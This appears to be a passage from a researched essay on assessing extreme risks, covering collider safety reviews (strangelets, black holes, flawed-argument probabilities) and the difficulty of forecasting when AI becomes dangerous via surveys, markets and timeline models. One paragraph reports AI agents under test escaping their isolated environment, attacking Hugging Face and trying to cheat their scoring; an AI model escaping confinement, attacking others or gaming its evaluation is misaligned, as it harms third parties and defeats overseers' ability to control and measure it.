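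Most of the review dealt with strangelets, which are small lumps of hypothetical "strange matter". Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two kinds of quark. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the Earth. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, strangelets to last long enough, their most stable charge to be negative, and the collider to be able to make them. The panel considered each condition unlikely. It cited a comparison between making a cold, dense strangelet in a hot collision and making an ice cube in a furnace.

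Cosmic rays also hit iron in the Moon's surface and have not destroyed it, but the comparison with a collider is imperfect because the collision products move at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever it makes flies on at high speed and may break up before it stops. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a new particle almost at rest.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to get round this by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any strangelets they made would be slow enough to drift into gas clouds and end up in new stars. Those stars would then explode, and astronomers would see far more explosions than they do. From this, they derived an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the argument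 does not cover a strangelet that lasts a millionth of a second, which could start to grow in the laboratory but would decay in space long before it reached a star.

The limits from the Moon depended just as heavily on assumptions. If iron collisions at lower energies were a fair substitute for gold collisions at RHIC, the chance of disaster was below one in 50 billion. If only iron collisions at RHIC's own energy counted, the limit rose to one in 100,000. If strangelets arose only from gold nuclei, at RHIC's energy and exactly at rest, the Moon's survival gave no limit. Jaffe and colleagues considered the last combination bizarre. They relied mainly on the theoretical arguments and saw the evidence from space as extra support.

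### CERN's reports and the dense stars

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned its own review before the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was finished. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, found no basis for any conceivable threat. By then, some new theories had added extra dimensions of space, in which gravity could be strong enough at short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes. The 2003 group relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that such holes would evaporate almost at once.

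Nobody had observed this evaporation, and some physicists hoped to use the LHC to test it. Critics asked whether a safety case should depend on a prediction that the experiment might disprove. In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter, sued in Hawaii to stop the machine from starting, Physics World reported. CERN had already asked five physicists, four of them on its own staff, to update the review.

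Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, again began with cosmic rays. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck it, so nature has carried out the whole LHC programme here about 100,000 times. The authors then took up the objection that the LHC's products would move more slowly, and answered it in steps:

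1. By standard theory, the LHC cannot make black holes. If extra dimensions allow it to, the holes should evaporate. Even without Hawking's argument, a hole that formed from quarks should be able to decay back into quarks.
2. If the holes were nevertheless stable, most would carry an electric charge. Charged holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, however fast they started. Billions would have collected there by now, with no visible effect.
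3. If they were both stable and neutral, those from cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while slow ones from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, would stop even the fast ones.

The last step relied on a long calculation by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. If space and time had seven or more dimensions in total, a black hole would need billions of years to harm the Earth. If they had five or six, it might grow faster inside the Earth, but it would also destroy a white dwarf in much less time than the white dwarfs astronomers observe have existed.

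This argument is better than the 2003 one because it works even if Hawking was wrong. It still needs good data on the right kind of star, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that it ultimately relied on eight white dwarfs. A five-member panel set up by the CERN Scientific Policy Committee reviewed the work and agreed with it.

The physicists' conclusion stayed the same from 1999 to 2008 while their reasons for it changed. Each new argument addressed a real gap in the previous one and relied less on untested theory. Although a sceptic may suspect that the physicists had decided on the answer first, one would expect a sound case to develop this way.

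### Evidence that only survivors can see

The evidence from the sky has another weakness. Even if a typical region of space were destroyed every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check the record would find their own planet intact. Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the collider's review had overlooked this.

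Scientists can test whether black holes and strangelets are a danger by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as other planets and very old stars. This doesn't work for a bubble of new vacuum, because it travels at the speed of light and would reach us at the same moment we saw it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age. If bubbles were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached them. But the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike less than once in a billion years. They took collider disasters to be at least a thousand times rarer, which gave a risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

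Kent soon objected, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the date of the Earth's formation proves nothing about most catastrophes. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so planets that form late are as likely as early ones to survive for a given time. The date is informative only if the catastrophe also stops later planets from forming, as vacuum decay would. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom confined the argument to vacuum decay and thanked Kent for finding loopholes in the first version. Kent also noted that, on the RHIC panel's more cautious assumptions, collider disasters would be only ten times rarer than natural ones, so the limit on their probability would be 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

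### How small a risk is small enough?

In his 2003 paper, Kent had made the more basic criticism that nobody involved in the RHIC reviews had said beforehand what probability of destroying the Earth would be acceptable. In the first version of their report, the RHIC panel wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the remark and stated in the revised version that they did not attempt to decide what was acceptable. According to Kent, the laboratory did not try to have the experiment reauthorised on the revised case.

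Kent suggests how the panel may have gone wrong. If a catastrophe at RHIC were certain, then on the panel's cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would have been one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster but almost no evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

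Kent multiplied each limit by the six billion people then alive. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows an expected 120 deaths, and one in 100,000 allows 60,000. He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Under British rules on radioactive waste, a chance of more than one in a million a year of killing about five people was too high. An equally strict rule for colliders would require the risk of killing everyone to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and below 10⁻²² if future generations counted too. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel at the time, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others proposed accepting a risk smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, which is perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not entitle anyone to add a new one.

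His figures are upper limits on the risk, so they do not show that RHIC was dangerous, and he accepts that the true risk may be exactly zero. He also considered only the limits from astronomy, while the panel relied mostly on theory. But he was right that physicists have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, and that it is better to set the threshold for acceptable risk before anyone knows the result.

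### Errors in the argument itself

A threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ also raises the question of whether any argument can be reliable enough to meet it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that a long scientific argument contains a mistake is very much larger than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take this into account:

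P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. Then

P(harm) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the report claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction hardly matters for a large risk, so a claimed risk of 10% would stay close to 10%.

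One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for P(flawed), the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the share that are flawed is higher, though it may be lower in physics than in biomedicine. The argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

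Such errors can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The most relevant example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers were leading experts who knew that the stakes were high, and they were wrong by a factor of between two and four. An error of that size in the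 energy balance in LA-602 would have eliminated its safety factor of 1.6. The other parts of that argument would still have held, especially the amount of fissile material a bomb would need.

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose one in 1,000 for illustration and admit that this term is very hard to estimate. If it were one in a million instead, the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. A flawed safety argument can still reach the right conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the RHIC review, but its conclusion held. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust figures such as 10⁻⁴⁰, but it cannot show that a collider carries a risk of one in a million.

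Additional arguments can reduce the risk that remains if an argument is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only once in a million times. If the chance of disaster is then one in 1,000, the risk from flawed arguments falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The safety case for the LHC benefits in this way because the evidence from dense stars still applies if black holes don't evaporate. However, arguments are rarely fully independent. If one flaw in ten undermined both arguments, they would fail together about once in 10,000 times, and the risk would be one in ten million. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and a separate team look for faults in them. They concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final word on the LHC.

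### The limits of calculation

Calculation worked well for the colliders because physicists had well-tested laws, could list the ways disaster might happen, and could point to similar collisions in nature. Strangelets were still harder to dismiss than black holes. Dar and colleagues explain that strangelets are a form of matter that is not fully understood, so someone can always invent another assumption that makes them dangerous.

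Most other technologies have no comparable natural record. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology from their limits because these dangers arise only after people develop the means to cause them. The risk also depends on human choices. LA-602 could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air, but no law of physics could be used to predict how many bombs governments would build or whether they would use them. An epidemiologist can estimate how far a virus with known properties would spread, but not whether somebody will release it. Unlike subatomic particles, people can also change their behaviour in response to a safety report.

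AI has both problems. Its effects depend on what people do with it, and there is no settled theory of how it will behave. Engineers know every arithmetical operation in a trained system, but they can't use this knowledge to derive what the system will do in a new situation. An argument for its safety might have a one in three chance of being flawed. The risk given by the formula would then depend mainly on how dangerous one believes AI would be if the argument failed, which is what the calculation was supposed to settle.

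*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) grants that probabilities for AI are imprecise and contested and have to come from experts' qualitative judgement, but argues that ordinary risk management differs only in degree. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to decide with whatever estimates they have.

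## Why is it hard to say when a technology will become dangerous?

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". His view was reasonable, because experiments that split nuclei used far more energy than they released. Physicists fired charged particles at the nuclei, and nearly all the particles missed. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of using neutrons instead, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, because neutrons have no electric charge. He realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, and the reaction would keep growing by itself.

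Szilard did not know which element would do this. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and tested several elements that did not work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, a process now called fission. Within months, physicists in Paris and New York showed that each split releases more neutrons. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery of fission and less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

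Physicists could calculate that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody in 1933 could have calculated when one would be built. Rutherford was wrong about what was possible, and even Szilard, who was right, could not have given a date because he didn't know whether a suitable element existed. In the timing condition, H is usually the least certain of the three quantities. Scientists can plan the length of a study, and officials have some idea how long it takes to pass a law, but the arrival of a danger depends on discoveries and decisions that nobody has made yet.

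### Disputed milestones

A forecast needs an event that people can later agree has happened. "Atomic power" could have meant a reactor that sustains its own reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved in December 1942, a bomb, which the United States first tested in July 1945, or a power station that supplies electricity, which the Soviet Union first had in 1954. Rutherford was talking about power, and even an accurate forecast of the first atomic power station would have given a date nine years after the bomb had made the technology dangerous.

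Forecasters of AI mostly ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but they disagree about exactly what it is and even whether it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the researchers thought such a system already existed, another 24% expected one within two years, and 4% thought nobody could ever build one. A small online poll is poor evidence of how common each opinion is, but it does show that researchers who were given the same definition and could use the same AI systems still disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

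Better definitions would resolve only part of the disagreement about dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, conclude that differing definitions explain some of it. But people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

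A system can also do harm without reaching any of these milestones. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. A forecast of AGI for 2040 would not have helped anyone prepare for this attack.

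### Conditions that must all hold

Most dangerous technologies depend on several things going right for their builders. An atomic bomb was possible only if fission released enough neutrons, engineers could separate the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, the bomb could be small enough to carry, and a government would pay for the factories. In 1939, Niels Bohr thought that separating the uranium would require turning a whole country into a factory. He was roughly right about the scale of the effort, but he did not expect a government to attempt it.

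Suppose that a technology needs four conditions and that each has a 70% chance of holding by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

Suppose an outcome requires four conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are met is about 24%. If they are always met or missed together, perhaps because all of them depend on the same funding, the chance is 70%. If there is an even chance that a common cause determines all four, and they are otherwise independent, it is about 47%. A forecaster who correctly judges the chance of each condition can therefore still be wrong by a factor of almost three about the chance of the outcome.

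People often overestimate the chance that a technology will become dangerous, because a story made of likely steps sounds likely as a whole. Sceptics can underestimate it by splitting the process into ten steps instead of four, giving each a 70% chance, and multiplying to get about 3%. But the steps are rarely independent. For example, a government that has paid for three of them will try harder to complete the fourth.

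A technology may also have more than one route to success. If two independent routes each have a 24% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 42%. The American bomb project pursued both uranium and plutonium, and the two routes produced working bombs within a month of each other. Rutherford's objection was sound for the method he knew, but it did not cover other methods.

### Secrecy and surprise

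Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing on fission early in 1939, but the group in Paris refused. From 1940, American physicists did withhold their papers. Anyone who judged progress by the journals would have thought fission research had almost stopped when it was speeding up. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers were missing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but he could not tell from the missing papers how close they were to building one.

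AI companies keep much of their work private for commercial reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. One of the most common worries was that AI would speed up its own development out of public view. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This may be because the company researchers knew more, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work for such companies, and interviews can't show which.

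Some developments surprise even the people who make them. Hahn and Strassmann were studying what they thought were heavy elements close to uranium, and could hardly believe that the nucleus had split. Fermi's group in Rome had already split uranium in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but almost no one followed this up. Physicists could have discovered fission more than four years earlier, and no trend in the published results would have shown how close they were.

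Expected breakthroughs can also fail to arrive. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, there is still no fusion power station.

The date would be very uncertain even if forecasters knew the exact odds, and in practice they have to guess them. Suppose a technology needs one discovery, and the chance of making it is exactly 5% each year. There is about an even chance that the discovery comes within 13 or 14 years, but there is also a 5% chance that it comes in the first year and a 5% chance that it takes more than 58 years.

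### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast about a technology may affect the people who build it. Two forecasts about the atomic bomb helped to bring about the futures they described. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was already interested. Fear that Germany would succeed first helped to persuade the American and British governments to spend heavily on a bomb. German officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their own programme small.

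A warning can also prevent what it predicts if people take precautions in response. Sarma and colleagues call this two-way influence reflexivity and consider it one obstacle to checking forecasts of AGI. Some forecasters now avoid the problem by predicting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows down. Such forecasts are clearer, but if companies or governments do slow down, nobody can check whether they were right.

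### Early predictions of human-level AI

People have predicted human-level AI since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A date 20 years away is near enough to make the prediction seem important, but the predictor will seldom have to answer for a mistake that far in the future.

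Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, later found that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their finding that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead does not depend on that column. But people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date, so public statements are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

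Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking people who had not volunteered an opinion. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, roughly 27 to 38 years ahead. Three of the four groups were small or had a special interest in the subject, so larger surveys of ordinary AI researchers soon became more influential.

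### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It separately asks when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

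| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two surveys went to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and the later ones to authors from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts reported the 2022 result as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning. The figures for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

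To calculate these dates, surveyors ask each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. That year is commonly called a median, but it is not simply the middle respondent's answer. The method keeps each person's uncertainty, which matters because it is large. In 2023 the average curve reached 10% by 2027, only four years ahead, and 50% by 2047.

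Respondents' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. Surveyors asked half of the 2023 respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. On the all-tasks question, people asked for years put the chance at 50% within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities put it at 50% within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the headline year of 2047.

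The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest survey. A machine that can do every task can already do every occupation, if occupations consist of tasks, so the date for tasks should be the later one. Respondents instead gave a later date for occupations, and Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents also considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties. Some may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. The wording of the question changes the date by half a century or more, while eight years of progress in AI moved the all-tasks date by 19 years.

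The change over time is better evidence than any single date, because the surveys repeated the same wording. The expected date for AI to do all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers therefore changed their minds much more about when AI would do all tasks than about when it would do specific ones. This is partly because they already expected most of the specific tasks within ten years, so those dates could not move 13 years earlier. It may also be that the general mood strongly affects the date researchers give for all tasks.

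The surveys also include questions about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version from 2023, about how likely it is that further progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a comparably lasting and serious way. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to Portfolio, the median in the latest survey rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. This version of the question gives no date, so someone expecting a catastrophe in 2035 and someone expecting one in 2300 could give the same answer. It also counts a permanent loss of human control along with extinction, so the 10% is not the researchers' estimate for extinction alone.

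The sample has weaknesses too. For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of people replied. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for bias in who replied and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but they could compare only characteristics they had data on. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found its names. As with fission in 1940, the people who know most about recent progress are the hardest to find in the journals. AI Impacts also collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, so they predate a great deal of progress in AI.

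### Panels, crowds and models

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveys a fixed group more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

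Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The definition of AGI is also demanding, because an AI system must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Nobody can check these dates yet, but the panel also makes predictions with nearer deadlines. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament on extinction risk also expected some AI results later than they came. These mistakes count against the late dates, but less than they might seem to, because a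 system can do very well on a benchmark and still be unreliable at ordinary work.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker version has to pass a few tests, including one of conversation and one on an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a model car from instructions. These tests are clear, but a system could pass them without being able to replace a professional in every office job.

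The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, has changed its dates more often than the others. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the group had used a new forecasting model and postponed its dates by about four years, with an "automated coder" arriving around May 2031.

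An automated coder is an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date by which they thought there was a 50% chance that an automated coder would exist. Daniel Kokotajlo's date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070, a range of about 43 years.

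One of their methods is simple enough to check by hand. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, U the factor that an automated coder would provide, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. If that growth stays steady, the time left is

t = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated that u is 2, U is 20 and d is 5 months. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But estimates of u differ. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, although it thought its method gave figures that were too low. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated 4 times on average, and may have overestimated. If u is 1.2, the date becomes May 2029, and if it is 4, September 2027. Uncertainty about the current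 speed-up therefore shifts the forecast by 20 months, even if the trend lasts.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds again in response to a new METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

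All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. This means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, so Lifland's expectations had moved by at least two years in three months. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and admit that it may contain errors. They do not yet know why their model was wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the past rate.

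| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
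| Metaculus | July 2026 | Passes a short list of tests ("weakly general") | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Passes a harder list that includes robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates span seven decades, but the forecasters disagree less than this suggests, because they define the milestone differently. An AI that can replace a programmer could well exist long before one that can do every job. Different definitions don't explain the whole gap, though, because a system able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 would presumably help build machines for other intellectual work soon afterwards. Anyone who expects the first in 2027 and the second in 2050 therefore needs to explain the delay. The forecasters mostly disagree about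 how much AI will speed up its own development and how hard the remaining work will be.

Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but less than if the methods were independent, because the forecasters read the same news and each other's forecasts and so can make the same mistake. The AI Futures forecasts also moved to later dates in 2025 before moving earlier again.

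### Will there be an alarm?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people should not expect an obvious sign that AI is about to become dangerous. He cited a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a form. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but far fewer did when others in the room stayed calm, because nobody wanted to look foolish. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. In his view, no event in AI would have that effect until it was too late to do much.

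Experts have sometimes thought an invention was remote shortly before they made it themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Fermi gave a uranium chain reaction about a 10% chance in 1939, then produced one in 1942.

One reader on MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's examples, which leave out inventions that seemed remote and turned out to be. But his argument still holds if experts feel that an invention is decades away both when it is and when it isn't, because the feeling is then not a good reason to relax.

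Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed in 2020 watching for "canaries", early achievements such as fully self-driving cars that would show human-level AI was getting closer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that this works only if there is plenty of time between the canaries and human-level AI. Under the timing condition, a canary is useful only if more than J + A remains after it appears.

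People would also have to agree on the sign and remember that they had agreed. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, many people once thought that AGI would be close when machines could beat humans at chess or Go, pass a conversation test, create art or drive cars. Machines have since done all of these, and none was widely taken as the signal. Some observers may have changed their criteria after machines met them. But chess was a poor sign, because a machine could win without being able to do much else. Anyone who had sounded the alarm in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion, would have been decades too early.

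The history of other technologies is evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, that people will not act without an alarm. Biologists stopped their recombinant DNA experiments after an open letter, although no accident had prompted them. Governments agreed to limit CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole. That discovery did act as an alarm, but it came almost eleven years after the first warning. Katja Grace similarly objected in 2021 that societies often respond to a risk as evidence and respected opinion gradually build up. Relying on this slower response assumes there is enough time.

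METR's report of November 2026 is the nearest thing to a test so far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several well-known forecasters who moved their dates sharply earlier because of it. He complains that they should have done so months before, since the companies had already described their pace of development, and worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. So one report did persuade many specialists at once, as an alarm would. But they already followed the subject closely, and even they disagreed about what it meant.

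### Using a date forecast

A planner usually needs to know the probability that the danger will arrive within J + A years, the time a study and the response to it will take, rather than the most likely date. In the 2023 survey, the estimated chance of machines able to do every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A government that needs three years to prepare would have to start in 2044 to be ready by 2047, but in 2024, a few months after the survey, to be ready by 2027. A 10% chance justifies the earlier start if preparation would prevent the loss and the possible loss is more than ten times the cost of preparing.

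This makes the early end of a forecast more important than the middle, and forecasters should always give it, but it is also harder to get right. Kokotajlo's model gave a probability of less than 4% to something that seems to have happened within three months. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but it is a good reason to treat a stated 4% or 10% as approximate. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to measure calibration against. Until it does, the best available check is how well the same people predict results due within a year or two.

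Sarma and colleagues recommend using dates to build scenarios rather than as targets. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Officials can similarly ask what they would do if AI research became mostly automatic within two years, and what they would do if it took twenty. They can also decide beforehand which observations should make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or for the automation of more than half of AI research. Officials can check for such signs every month, which they can't do with a prediction for 2047.

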